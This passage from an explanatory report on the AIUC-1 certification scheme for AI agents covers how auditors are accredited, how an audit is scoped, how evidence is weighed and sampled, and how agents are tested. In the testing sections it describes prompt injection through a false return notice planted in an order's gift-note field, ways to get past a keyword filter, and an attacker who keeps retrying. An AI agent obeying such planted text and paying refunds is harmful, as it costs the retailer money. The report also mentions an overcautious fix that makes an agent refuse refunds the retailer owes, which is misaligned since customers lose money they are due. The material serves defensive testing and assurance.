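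AIUC can't judge a firm's audit until the firm has a client, and a client may not want a firm with no status in the scheme. Provisional accreditation solves this problem by giving the firm a status before its work has been judged. A firm seeking accreditation from ANAB has the same problem, but it normally has to pass the witness audit before it can call itself accredited. Sensiba could advertise its provisional accreditation while AIUC was still judging its work. That is fair to buyers as long as firms say clearly that the accreditation is provisional, as Sensiba did.

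A witness audit is a sensible test for this job because it shows how an auditor works, which an examination or a list of qualifications wouldn't. In an audit of the refund agent's seller, for example, the observer could see whether the auditor opened the production configuration to find the refund limit or accepted a screenshot from a test system. She could also see whether the auditor understood a log of tool calls without the seller's engineers explaining every line.

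However, one audit is a small sample, and an observer at Cresta would have learned little about how well Sensiba checks a coding agent. Under the ISO rules, accreditation bodies deal with this by accrediting firms for particular standards and fields. It is unclear whether AIUC limits a firm's accreditation to certain kinds of agent.

The other firms' announcements contain less detail. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced provisional accreditation on 13 May and did not mention a witness audit. In its February announcement, Schellman called the arrangement a partnership and mentioned neither a provisional stage nor a witness audit. As the first auditor, Schellman may have helped work out how an AIUC-1 audit should run, which would have made it hard for AIUC to test the firm against established practice.

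| Firm | Status with AIUC | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | First authorised auditor | 3 February 2026 |
| Coalfire | Provisional accreditation | 13 May 2026 |
| Sensiba | Provisional, then full accreditation | Summer 2026 and 4 November 2026 |
| BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind | Auditors in the scheme according to Sensiba, which did not give their level | Summer 2026 |

BSI also takes part, with its narrower audit of operational controls. KPMG is an applicant and an adviser, so it doesn't belong in the table. It announced that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI agents and would join the consortium that advises on the standard. KPMG may become an auditor later, since AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship".

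Schellman's status is the one people most often get wrong. ANAB accredited the firm for ISO/IEC 42001 only and had no part in choosing it for AIUC-1. The firm's press release (Schellman, 2026) is confusing because its headline calls Schellman the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1, while its text says "authorized". It also quotes the chief executive, Avani Desai, mentioning the ANAB accreditation and the AIUC-1 role in the same sentence. Fieldguide adds to the confusion by describing its AIUC-1 certification as "conducted by Schellman", though AIUC issued the certificate.

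A buyer would need to know more than a firm's status to judge what AIUC's accreditation is worth. The announcements from Schellman and Coalfire, and Sensiba's announcement of its provisional status, don't cover the qualifications an audit team needs, how often AIUC rechecks a firm, the grounds for withdrawing accreditation, who would hear an appeal, or the rules on independence. Sensiba recommends that applicants begin with a gap assessment and invites them to talk to its staff about certification. If the same firm could tell the seller how to fix its refund controls and then audit them, it would be judging its own advice. The retailer should ask AIUC for its rules on this.

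AIUC has an advantage over an ISO accreditation body because it issues every certificate, so it can read every auditor's report and compare the findings with its own test results. If an auditor reported that an agent's refund limit worked and AIUC's testers then got past it, AIUC would know at once that something was wrong with the audit or the control. An accreditation body such as ANAB might find a similar mistake only if it happened to review that file. How much this helps depends on whether AIUC follows up on such differences, and its wish to see the scheme grow could discourage it from doing so.

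### PCI and HITRUST as precedents

Owners of cybersecurity standards accredited their own assessors long before AIUC did. For example, companies that handle payment cards have to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card brands founded in 2006, maintains the standard and decides which firms may assess companies against it. These firms are called Qualified Security Assessors.

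The Council publishes its requirements for assessor firms. A firm must be independent of the companies it assesses and carry insurance. Its assessors must hold recognised professional certifications, take the Council's training, pass its examination and requalify every year. The Council also reviews samples of their reports. If a firm's work is poor, the Council can put the firm into remediation, which is shown in the public list of assessors, or revoke its qualification, and the firm can appeal.

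The Council doesn't test shops or issue them certificates. The assessor writes a report on the shop, and the shop's bank and the card brands decide how to act on it. Because the brands and banks bear part of the cost of card fraud, they have a reason to want strict assessors.

HITRUST is closer to AIUC. This American organisation began with the protection of health data, and companies in other industries now also use its security framework. HITRUST approves outside assessor firms and trains their staff. The assessors do most of the examination and submit their work to HITRUST, whose reviewers check each submission and can send it back with questions before HITRUST issues the certificate.

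Hospitals and insurers have asked for HITRUST certificates for years, although HITRUST also approves the assessors, so buyers may accept the same arrangement elsewhere. Their acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement is as reliable as outside accreditation, because customers can accept a certificate without knowing how good the audits behind it are. AIUC also runs the technical tests and sells insurance, so it has more at stake in each result than the PCI Council has.

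FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, set the requirements for its assessors but relied on A2LA, an independent accreditation body, to check whether firms met them. AIUC could do the same with its auditors and still control AIUC-1's text and tests.

| Scheme | Who checks the auditor | Against what | How often | Who can remove the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accreditation body such as ANAB or UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Visits normally no more than two years apart; full reassessment within five years | The accreditation body |
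| SOC 2 | State boards, and peer reviewers from other accounting firms | Licensing law and the AICPA's attestation and quality standards | Peer review every three years | The state board, for the licence; the AICPA, for a place in peer review |
| PCI DSS | The PCI Security Standards Council | The Council's published qualification requirements | Requalification every year, plus reviews of sample reports | The Council |
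| HITRUST | HITRUST | HITRUST's requirements for assessors | A review of each assessment submitted | HITRUST |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC's accreditation rules | A witness audit before full accreditation; later checks unclear | AIUC, as the accrediting body |

Many firms work under several of these schemes. Schellman describes itself as an accounting firm, an ISO certification body, and a PCI, HITRUST and FedRAMP assessor. The scrutiny it gets under those schemes gives buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents some reassurance, since a firm that cut corners in all its work would probably be caught under one of them. But neither ANAB nor the PCI Council has any reason to examine Schellman's AIUC-1 files.

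### The AICPA's collaboration with AIUC

On 19 October 2026, Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered on an "assurance certification", which they claim provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. Two days later, The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), described it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. On 24 November, the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, released a podcast episode on what "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1" adds.

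The AICPA had been looking at AI assurance for some time. *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) summarises a July 2025 AICPA webcast in which Cathy Cobey, who leads work on responsible AI at the accounting firm EY, discussed how accountants could help build trust in AI. She argued that they would probably need new industry-specific frameworks that covered what AI systems do as well as how companies govern them. AIUC-1's tests of agents partly meet that need, and AIUC in turn gets access to a profession with thousands of licensed firms.

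The collaboration doesn't appear to have changed who accredits AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body on 4 November, more than two weeks after the news. Reports of the launch describe a joint product and do not mention the AICPA taking over supervision of AIUC's auditors.

The new product could still bring some AIUC-1 work under the accounting profession's rules, depending on how its two parts fit together. Accountants already offer a type of report, usually called SOC 2+, in which they examine a company against the SOC 2 criteria and another set, such as HITRUST's, and give an opinion on both. If the new product follows that format, the accountant's conclusions about the AIUC-1 controls would be part of the attestation. A peer reviewer could then select that report and check whether the evidence supported it, and a state board could discipline the accountant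 for careless work. Firms that aren't licensed accountants, such as BSI, couldn't sign the report.

If the product is instead a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate sold together, peer reviewers would continue to oversee the report and AIUC the certificate. The term "assurance certification" fits either version because it combines assurance, which accountants normally give through a signed opinion, with certification, which they normally leave to certification bodies.

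The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Umesh (2026) reported on 29 October, in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, that the AICPA had opened a consultation on the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use to judge a company's controls. The AICPA's magazine refers to proposed changes to the "description criteria", which cover how a company describes its system in the report. Either set of changes would affect what a SOC 2 report contains, but not peer review or licensing.

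Neither version of the joint product would put AIUC's own tests under peer review, because peer reviewers examine accounting firms. A retailer that receives a combined report should therefore find out whether the accountant's opinion covers the control that limits refunds or whether only AIUC vouches for it.

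## Setting the scope and collecting the evidence

Even a careful, competent auditor can audit the wrong product, so she and the seller have to agree which agent she will examine before she collects any evidence. That agreement limits what the retailer can later learn from the certificate.

### From the kickoff to the evidence request

The audit starts with a kickoff. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor and the client use it to define the product or agent, identify the people responsible for it, review its architecture and agree on what evidence the audit will need. For the refund agent, the seller might send a product manager, an engineer and someone from its security team. The engineer would draw the path of a customer's message from the chat window, through the agent's instructions and the model, to the tools that read orders and pay out money. The auditor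 won't examine any part of that path that the parties leave out of scope.

According to Schellman, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This order makes sense for managing risk, but a seller that wants certification quickly may prefer to start with the agent that will pass most easily.

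The applicant and its auditor also complete a scoping questionnaire that helps determine which requirements apply, according to *What is AIUC-1* by CompliancePoint, a security and compliance consultancy. An internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer controls than one that talks to customers and handles sensitive records, so the refund agent would have to meet most of the controls.

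The next step is the gap assessment, which compares each applicable requirement with what the seller already has. Schellman says AIUC's staff do this work, while Sensiba says the auditor helps with it.

The seller can close many gaps within weeks. It can name the person who approves changes to the agent's instructions or write the missing plan for a data breach, but it can't recreate records it didn't keep. Suppose the gap assessment shows that the seller deletes its records of tool calls after 14 days. Even if an engineer changes that setting the same day, an auditor who arrives five weeks later will have only about seven weeks of refunds to examine. AIUC-1's logging requirement, E015, calls for "appropriate retention periods" and gives no number, so a seller should check its logs months before applying.

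The auditor then sends an evidence request, a list of the items she needs for each control. She should name specific items, because a request for "documents about refund controls" would bring in whatever has that title. For example, she could request the agent's tool permissions as exported from the production system on a stated date, the code that enforces the refund limit, and a complete list of refunds over a stated period. She should pick the sample of refunds from that list herself.

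Schellman estimates that the whole process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks. Fin traces that range to AIUC's certification page, and a longer one of five to ten weeks to AIUC's FAQ. CompliancePoint repeats the longer range, but only for organisations that already have AI governance in place. Both ranges therefore seem to be AIUC's estimates, which auditors and vendors pass on. They are plausible for a seller with good records, but a seller with no logs and no named owners will probably need longer. The time also has to cover closing the gaps and testing the agent, so the auditor gets only part of it.

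### A scope statement for the refund agent

A scope statement describes exactly what the auditor examined. The following is an invented example for the refund agent.

| Item | In scope |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Refund Agent 4.2, as the seller runs it for paying customers |
| Standard | AIUC-1, July 2026 release |
| Underlying model | One named model and its dated version, which the agent reaches through the provider's API |
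| Instructions | Version 31 of the seller's instructions, plus the retailer's refund policy |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund to the original payment method, handover to an employee |
| Permissions | Reads only the orders of the customer in the conversation; refunds up to $200 alone, and more with an employee's approval |
| Data flows | Messages and order details go to the model provider; records of tool calls stay with the seller for 12 months |
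| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Channels | Web chat |
| Exclusions | Email, telephone, store credit, and any tool that a retailer adds itself |

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends drawing the boundary at about this level of detail. It says the boundary may also include the agent's memory, any sub-agents, and the arrangements for monitoring and recovery. AIUC argues that assessing only the underlying model can't show whether a particular deployment has the right controls.

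AIUC also uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an organisation has authorised an AI system to work. If the retailer can change the $200 limit on a settings page and raises it to $2,000, it still has version 4.2 of the agent, but the auditor never examined the agent with that much authority. Under a supplemental control in E017, the seller documents which security duties belong to the platform and which belong to the company that deploys it. A retailer should ask for this document even though the seller can be certified without it.

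Suppose the seller removes the refund tool from the table. It might do so innocently, because the tool connects to each retailer's own payment provider and the seller considers that connection the retailer's responsibility. The auditor would still check how the agent restricts its tools, but only for order lookups. AIUC's testers would still try to provoke unauthorised actions, but the agent they tested would have no way to pay anyone. A planted instruction could then trigger a payment at the retailer even if it had caused only a wrong answer in the test.

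Every statement in the resulting certificate would be true, and the retailer could rely on the findings about customer data, such as whether one shopper can see another's orders. But the retailer wanted the certificate because of refunds, and it would learn almost nothing about them. The badge would show the same product name as if refunds had been covered.

The less obvious entries, such as language and channel, matter for similar reasons. If the retailer has customers in Quebec, it can learn little from English and Spanish findings about how well the agent's filters handle French. An email can carry hidden instructions in an attachment, but web chat may not allow attachments.

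Public descriptions of scope are usually much shorter than this table. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the scope for UiPath, which sells automation software, "included Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents, and Autopilot". UiPath names the same three products in its announcement, *AIUC-1 certification*. A customer can't tell from product names which tools the agents could call during the audit. Sellers have a legitimate reason to keep the public version short, because requirement B003 has them limit what they publish about their systems, including configurations that could help an attacker. The full statement therefore belongs in the audit report, which a seller can share under a confidentiality agreement.

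Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* warns that a vendor can certify a general-purpose chatbot and leave the agent that does the customer's work untested. Fieldguide, itself a seller, recommends its own certificate, which is in an "audit and advisory category", as the better kind. Its customers can learn from the category what sort of work the test scenarios imitate, but they still need the full scope statement to find out which tools the agent had.

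The scope of a certificate can also name an agent when the certificate is for something else. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement that mentions a "Debra AI Agent", but the certificate covers the management system that governs the company's role as a provider of that agent. A buyer who saw only the name could easily think that an auditor had examined the agent itself.

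### Who decides what counts as the agent

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects to letting the vendor choose the scope because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore also decides what counts as one, and could present the chat component as the agent while treating the refund service behind it as ordinary software.

AIUC's scoping guidance, as of the third-quarter 2026 release, partly addresses this problem by matching requirements to an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context. AIUC had introduced a questionnaire about capabilities in the first quarter, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*. Under these rules, a seller whose agent writes code can't quietly skip the requirement on insecure code, and two auditors assessing the same agent should list similar requirements.

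But the guidance applies after the seller has chosen the agent. If the seller presents the refund agent without its refund tool, the questionnaire will produce the correct requirements for an agent that can't pay refunds. CompliancePoint also lists "organizational ambition" among the scoping considerations, which suggests that the applicant's wishes still affect the scope.

In its July response, AIUC proposed that the Financial Stability Board define an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, "select, sequence, and execute actions". It proposed a separate term, "agentic system", for the whole arrangement of models, tools, permissions, people and environment around the agent. These definitions would answer much of Zeltser's point if they were binding on applicants, but AIUC offered them for another body's glossary, and the July requirements and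 controls use "agent" without defining it. In practice the scheme seems to use the word loosely. Fin's examples of systems that may fall into scope include summarisation and image-generation agents, and a tool that only summarises text hardly selects and sequences actions.

Zeltser is right that vendors have this discretion, but they have it under other schemes too. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) for METR, an evaluation non-profit, covers one named system, the "production Inspect Action platform". A certification body can hardly force a company to submit every product it makes. But AIUC could require the seller to list every tool the agent can call in production and to publish the names of those left out of the audit. The retailer would then see that a refund tool was missing without having to know to ask.

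Until AIUC adopts such a rule, buyers' best protection is to follow Zeltser's advice and identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He tells them to treat a phrase such as "the agent", without those details, as a sign that the certificate probably doesn't cover what they use.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

After settling the scope, the auditor has to establish that each safeguard exists, that it would stop the risk if it worked as intended, and that it did work over some period. Different kinds of evidence help with each of these to different degrees.

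Policies and contracts prove what a company has decided or promised, but not that it followed through. A refund policy shows that somebody set a limit, and a contract with the model provider may show that the provider agreed not to train on customers' messages. Sometimes, though, the document is itself the safeguard. Under A007, for instance, a seller can rely on the model provider's promise to cover claims for copyright infringement, and the auditor needs to read the clause to see whether it applies.

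In an interview, an employee can explain how a process works and where people get around it. If the policy requires a manager's approval and the support team says anyone on the shift can approve, the auditor has found something she would have missed in the documents. But people describe the process as they remember it or would like it to be. Accountants who examine controls for SOC 2 can't conclude from interviews alone that a control operated effectively.

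A configuration export shows one system's settings at one moment. The auditor should confirm that it comes from the production system, because a test system may have stricter limits than the one customers use. The change history is more useful than a single export because it also shows whether someone tightened the limits just before the audit.

Production code shows what the software will do whenever it follows a particular path. It is the best evidence of a safeguard's design, provided that the auditor checks the deployment record to confirm that customers run the same version. Code is less informative about AI agents, because much of their behaviour depends on the model. An auditor can read the instruction "never promise a refund outside the policy", but she can't tell from the code how often the model will follow it.

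Logs record what happened, so they are the main evidence that a safeguard worked. Incomplete logs are weaker evidence, and a seller could edit or delete an unfavorable entry. AIUC-1 has a control for logs that reveal tampering, but it is supplemental. If the seller hasn't adopted it, the auditor should compare the seller's logs with records the seller doesn't control, such as the payment company's.

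Records of past incidents show which safeguards failed and whether the seller repaired them. They may also include near misses, which AIUC defines as events that could have led to an incident but didn't because of timely detection, a working control or other circumstances. An empty file is hard to interpret, but if a seller's agent has paid thousands of refunds and the seller hasn't recorded one near miss, probably nobody was looking for them.

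The format of a SOC 2 report depends on whether the accountant examined only the design of controls or also their operation. METR's Type 1 report covers only design and has a section on the criteria and the related controls. The same section in a SOC 2 report on OneMeta, which sells translation software, also includes "tests of controls", because the accountant checked whether the controls worked over a period.

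AIUC-1 has no such pair of report types. In its consultation response, AIUC recommends evidence of both how controls were designed and whether they operated effectively in the deployed environment. But Fin describes the certification as a point-in-time assessment. An agent that went live a month before the audit can't have much of a record to examine. The retailer should check the report for the dates the evidence covers.

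### Refunds above $200

Suppose the seller claims that its agent never pays a refund above $200 without an employee's approval. Such approvals fall under D003.4, a supplemental control that the auditor examines only if the seller has chosen to include it.

She starts with the policy, which should state whether a refund of exactly $200 needs approval, who may approve it, and whether the limit applies to each refund or to each order. If it applies to each refund, a customer with a $380 order could ask for two refunds of $190, and the agent could pay both without breaking the rule.

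Next she reads the code. In a good design, the refund tool looks up the price in the order database, compares the refund with the limit, and holds any larger payment until an employee approves it. The agent has no other way to reach the payment company. A poor design might use whatever amount the model supplies, or release the money automatically if no employee answers within ten minutes. With either flaw, the safeguard runs as the engineers wrote it but doesn't reliably stop unapproved refunds over the limit.

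The limit may also exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. The auditor should be much more suspicious of the claim in that case, because the model might ignore the sentence in an unusual conversation or after a prompt injection. Auditors also need to test many more transactions than they would for a check in ordinary code. The same code will treat the next refund in the same way, so they often test only one or a few transactions of each type and then confirm that nobody has changed the code.

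Finally, she checks whether the control worked. Suppose the agent paid 40,000 refunds between April and September, and 2,400 of them were above $200. The auditor must draw her random sample of 60 from those 2,400, because a sample from all 40,000 would probably contain only three or four refunds to which the rule applied. She should also start from the payment company's records and look for the matching approvals. If she started from the approval log, she would see only approved refunds and miss any that had bypassed the check.

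If all 60 were approved before payment, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the large refunds lacked prior approval. If 5% had lacked it, the chance of drawing 60 approved refunds in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. She can't conclude that the rule always worked, because if 1% of the refunds (24) had bypassed it, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time.

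Suppose one refund in the sample, for $340, has no approval. One in 60 is 1.7%, and if that rate held for all 2,400 refunds, about 40 would be unapproved. But the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 7.7%, or roughly 185 refunds.

The cause of the failure matters more than these numbers. If the approval system was down that morning and an employee approved the refund by email, the decision was sound but the record was missing. If an employee approved it an hour after the payment, the control failed, even if the customer deserved the money. The most worrying explanation is a second path through the software. For example, customers who first ask for an exchange might reach an older refund function that never checks the amount. The failure rate on that path would be 100%, and the sample happened to catch one case. The auditor should then ask for every refund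 that took the older path instead of drawing another 60 at random.

An exception is therefore more alarming when the limit is enforced in code than when a person has to remember it, because an unapproved payment suggests that there is a way around the code. The auditor should record the exception as a nonconformity and, once the seller has repaired the fault, test refunds made since the repair. She shouldn't replace the refund that failed with another one and report a clean sample.

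The sample would also miss the customer who received two refunds of $190, because neither is above $200. To find such cases, the auditor would have to add up the refunds for each order.

AIUC-1's July text sets no sample size and no tolerable number of exceptions, so a less demanding auditor could look at only five refunds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, written for audits of AI applications against the Alliance's own controls, advises auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures because the technology and the regulations change quickly. That advice is reasonable, but it means the retailer has to look at what this particular auditor did.

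### How weak evidence looks in a report

The retailer can usually judge the evidence from the report's wording. The entries below are invented and all concern the same refund rule.

| Entry in the report | What the retailer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Management stated that refunds above $200 require approval | Someone at the seller described the rule |
| Inspected the refund policy dated 3 March | The rule exists on paper |
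| Viewed a screenshot of the approval screen | The screen exists, perhaps only in a test system |
| Inspected the refund code and the deployment record for version 4.2 | The check exists in the version that customers use, and the auditor could judge its design |
| Compared 60 of 2,400 refunds above $200, April to September, with approval records; one exception, from an older refund path | The check worked for most of the sampled refunds over six months, and the auditor found a way around it |

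The last entry is the only unfavorable one, and it is the best evidence in the table. A retailer that prefers a report without exceptions may choose the seller whose auditor looked least closely. "No exceptions noted" means little unless the report also states how many items the auditor checked, what period they covered, and which list she took them from. The phrase can be true even of a safeguard that nobody had occasion to use.

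The seller's explanation of an exception needs checking too. In OneMeta's SOC 2 report, management's responses to the exceptions are in a separate section of company-provided information. Accountants don't normally give an opinion on such a section. If the refund agent's seller says it has closed the older path, the retailer should look for a later test by the auditor that confirms it.

A report may also limit who can rely on it. Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), on the company behind the forum software, is available to anyone online, but its terms reserve it for the company's management, its customers and other parties who know the service well enough. Under those terms, other readers may not rely on it and gain no rights against the auditor, Schellman. A retailer that hasn't yet bought the refund agent should check whether the AIUC-1 report has similar terms, and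 ask to be included among its intended users before signing the contract.

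## Testing the agent and what the results can show

Refund records show only how the agent treated its actual customers, few of whom tried to cheat it. In technical testing, testers pose as dishonest customers thousands of times and count how often they succeed.

AIUC runs these tests itself, as it confirmed to the Financial Stability Board. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells security testing, says the auditor runs them, but AIUC is better placed to know.

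### From an incident to a scenario

A scenario consists of a prepared situation and a definition of failure. ElevenLabs, whose voice agents hold a certificate, reports that the scenarios are modelled on documented failures of real AI systems, and Fieldguide says the same. This keeps the tests realistic, but a new kind of attack may be added to the scenario library only after it has hurt someone.

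Suppose a shop's agent once refunded a camera that the customer had kept, because a false message in the order record said it had been returned. To test for this, a tester orders a $180 camera from a test account and writes in the gift-note box that the warehouse has received the return and a refund is due. She then asks the agent about her order. The agent looks it up, and the model reads the gift note alongside the genuine data. If the agent issues the refund, it fails the test. The $200 limit doesn't block the refund because the amount is below it.

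The tester can then easily turn one incident into a hundred runs by writing variants of the same trick. She can reword the message, put it in Spanish, hide it in the delivery instructions or split it between two fields.

The other main risks need different scenarios. The examples below are invented, while the requirements are those in the July 2026 release.

| Risk | What the tester tries | Where a failure shows | Requirement |
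|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Plants a false return notice in the order record | Payment log | B001 |
| Unsafe tool call | Talks the agent into refunding an order after the return period | Payment log | D004 |
| Data leakage | Asks for the delivery address on a stranger's order | The reply and the log of order lookups | D004, which covers restricted information |
| Invented answer | Asks about a price-match policy that the retailer doesn't have | The reply, compared with the real policy | D002 |
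| Out-of-scope answer | Asks whether a vitamin is safe with a heart medicine | The reply | C011 |

Schellman and Sensiba both list data leakage among the risks tested, although AIUC-1's data and privacy domain has no third-party test of its own. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that tests should cover both recovery after something goes wrong and interactions between agents, but AIUC-1 has no third-party testing requirement dedicated to either.

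The placement of hostile text matters as much as its wording. SC Media, a security trade publication, warns that testers who try only direct user prompts miss instructions hidden in retrieved documents or in data from other systems. It recommends planting hostile content in every source that feeds the model and recording which sources can override the agent's behaviour. If the record shows that gift notes can override the agent's instructions, the retailer can stop sending the notes to the agent.

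AIUC's staff discussed both black-box and white-box tests on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. A black-box tester sees only what a customer sees, while a white-box tester can also read the agent's instructions, code or logs, so she can target the fields the model takes as input. She can find in an afternoon a weakness that an outsider might need weeks to find, which is useful because attackers sometimes have that much time.

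In Harvey's announcement of its certificate for legal AI, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani stressed that the tests covered "the actual product". Schellman writes that AIUC evaluates the system's performance in production. Thousands of attempted frauds against a refund agent on a live payment account could move real money, so the tester would probably use dummy accounts or a copy of the system. The tester would have to confirm that the copy has the same model, instructions and limits as the version customers use.

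### Grading the runs

A test needs a way to decide whether each run was a failure. For a refund, software can check the payment log to see whether money moved. The log is better evidence than the conversation, because an agent can announce a refund it never made, or make one without mentioning it. AIUC recommends that monitoring look at the sequence and consequences of an agent's actions as well as its final output, and this advice also applies to testing.

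An invented answer is harder to grade. If the agent says that the retailer "usually" matches a competitor's price, for example, it may be unclear whether it has made up a policy. People can't read thousands of such replies quickly, so testers commonly have a second model grade them against written criteria and have people check some of its grades. The public accounts of AIUC's testing don't describe its graders.

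AIUC-1 leaves much of the judgement about severity to the seller. Under C001, the seller defines its own risk categories and severity levels, which should suit its circumstances and tolerance for risk. This makes sense because a wrong answer about shoe sizes is trivial compared with one about drug doses, which can kill. But the July text sets no common scale, so two sellers could label the same failure differently. A retailer that reads "no high-severity findings" should check what the seller counts as high.

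Severity should also depend on more than the loss in the test. Suppose the agent accepts a false return notice on a $900 laptop and calls the refund tool, but the code blocks the payment because it is above $200. Nothing was lost, but the finding isn't minor, because the deception worked on the model and a thief who asked for $180 would have been paid. Repeatability matters too, because a trick that works every time is far more dangerous than one that works once in a thousand attempts, even if each success costs the retailer the same $180.

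### Repair and retest

Before certification, the seller fixes the weaknesses that testing reveals, according to Sensiba. For adversarial tests, AIUC-1 suggests assigning each fix an owner and a deadline based on severity.

The quality of the repair is harder to judge than its date. To stop the gift-note trick, the seller's engineers could add a filter that blocks the phrase "return received", or make the refund tool check the warehouse's records before it pays. With either fix, the agent would pass a rerun of the original scenario. But an attacker can get past the filter by writing "the item is back with us", while a false note can't change the warehouse's records. So the tester should retest with wordings and fields that the engineers haven't seen.

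She should also rerun the other scenarios and add some honest refund requests. An overcautious fix can make the agent refuse refunds that the retailer owes, and the gift-note test wouldn't catch this, because an agent that refused every refund would pass it.

AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a report on an agent record the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repair and retest, and the remaining risk. The first-round findings are worth including even when the seller has fixed all of them. If one agent failed 300 of 5,000 runs at first and another failed two, the first probably has more undiscovered weaknesses, even if neither failed any runs in the final round.

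### The published figures

Companies usually publish how many tests their agents went through. In November 2025, UiPath described the scheme as quarterly testing across more than 1,000 risk scenarios. When it received its own certificate in March 2026, it gave a figure of more than 2,000. PowerToFly, which offers human evaluators for this kind of work, collects figures for Harvey and Cursor in its guide *AIUC-1 explained*.

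| Product | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UiPath's suite, including three named products | More than 2,000 scenarios | UiPath |
| ElevenLabs' voice agents | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories | ElevenLabs |
| Harvey's legal agents | More than 3,000 evaluations | PowerToFly |
| Cursor's coding agents | Thousands of evaluations in a dozen risk categories | PowerToFly |
| Fieldguide's audit agents | Thousands of scenarios | Fieldguide |
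| AIUC-1 testing in general | More than 5,000 scenarios | Mindgard |

These figures measure the amount of testing, but none of the companies says how many runs its agent failed, before or after repairs. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, which may mean that they had no failures or few enough to satisfy AIUC.

The unit isn't clear either. In its press release, UiPath calls them "scenarios", but its article on the certificate gives the same number as "technical evaluations". A tester who ran 100 scenarios 20 times each would have 2,000 evaluations. Mindgard explains that the figure of 5,000 describes coverage across categories, not 5,000 distinct techniques, since one category can include many versions of the same attack.

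No pass mark, test set or full report from AIUC appears to be public. The notes to the podcast episode with AIUC and Schellman claim that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't", but don't state how many failures an agent may have. The same notes mention a 100-page audit report, which the retailer would have to request from the seller.

AIUC has a good reason to keep the scenarios private, because sellers could tune their agents to a published set. It could still publish the number of scenarios in each category, the number of runs and the number of failures without helping sellers do that.

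### No failures in 5,000 runs

If the refund agent went through 5,000 runs without a failure, that would only put an upper limit on its failure rate, as with the auditor's 60 sampled refunds.

If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of failing, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05

The solution is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three". So the result is compatible with any rate from zero to 60 failures in 100,000 similar conversations. A retailer that loses at most $200 per failure might accept 60 failures, which would cost it no more than $12,000, but a hospital might not accept 60 wrong doses.

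A few failures wouldn't change the picture much. With one failure in 5,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.095%.

The bound covers the whole mixture of tests, but the retailer may care about only one part of it. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 for each of the 14 categories. If an agent had no failures in 417 independent tests of unsafe tool calls, the bound for that category would be about 0.72%, twelve times the bound for 5,000 runs.

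The results also apply only to similar conversations. Most real customers ask where their parcel is, and they will trigger fewer failures than a tester who attacks the agent. But they also make ordinary mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, which a library of hostile scenarios might not include. To estimate how often the agent fails in everyday use, the tester would need a random sample of everyday conversations.

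#### When the runs resemble each other

The calculation above treats the runs as independent and overstates the evidence if many of them are variants of one trick. An agent that ignores one false return notice will probably ignore the next, so the second run adds less information than the first.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it by calculating an effective sample size. For groups of m runs with a correlation of r between the results within a group, they divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 5,000 runs come in 50 groups of 100 variants with a correlation of 0.2. Then:

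5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 5,000 / 20.8 ≈ 240

The tester has about as much information as 240 independent runs would give her, so the upper bound rises to about 3/240, or 1.25%. The same clean result is therefore consistent with up to 1,250 failures in 100,000 similar conversations, instead of 60. The correction is approximate.

Adding new kinds of attack lowers the bound much more than adding paraphrased variants of the same attacks, which barely changes it. If the tester doubled the variants to 200 per group, she would have 10,000 runs but an effective sample of only about 245. If she kept the total at 5,000 runs but spread them over 100 groups of 50, the effective sample would rise to about 463 and the bound would fall to about 0.65%.

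The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a test with no failures can't confirm it, because a tester needs some failures to see whether they cluster. The tester could estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that failed more often. Without such data, the report should at least give the number of groups as well as the number of runs.

#### A patient attacker

An honest customer uses the agent a few times a year, but an attacker can retry after every failure and needs to succeed only once.

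Suppose each attempt has a 0.05% chance of working, independently of the others. A clean result in 5,000 independent runs doesn't rule this out, because 0.05% is below the 0.06% bound. An attacker who makes 2,000 attempts would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^2,000). A script can make that many attempts quickly unless something slows it down.

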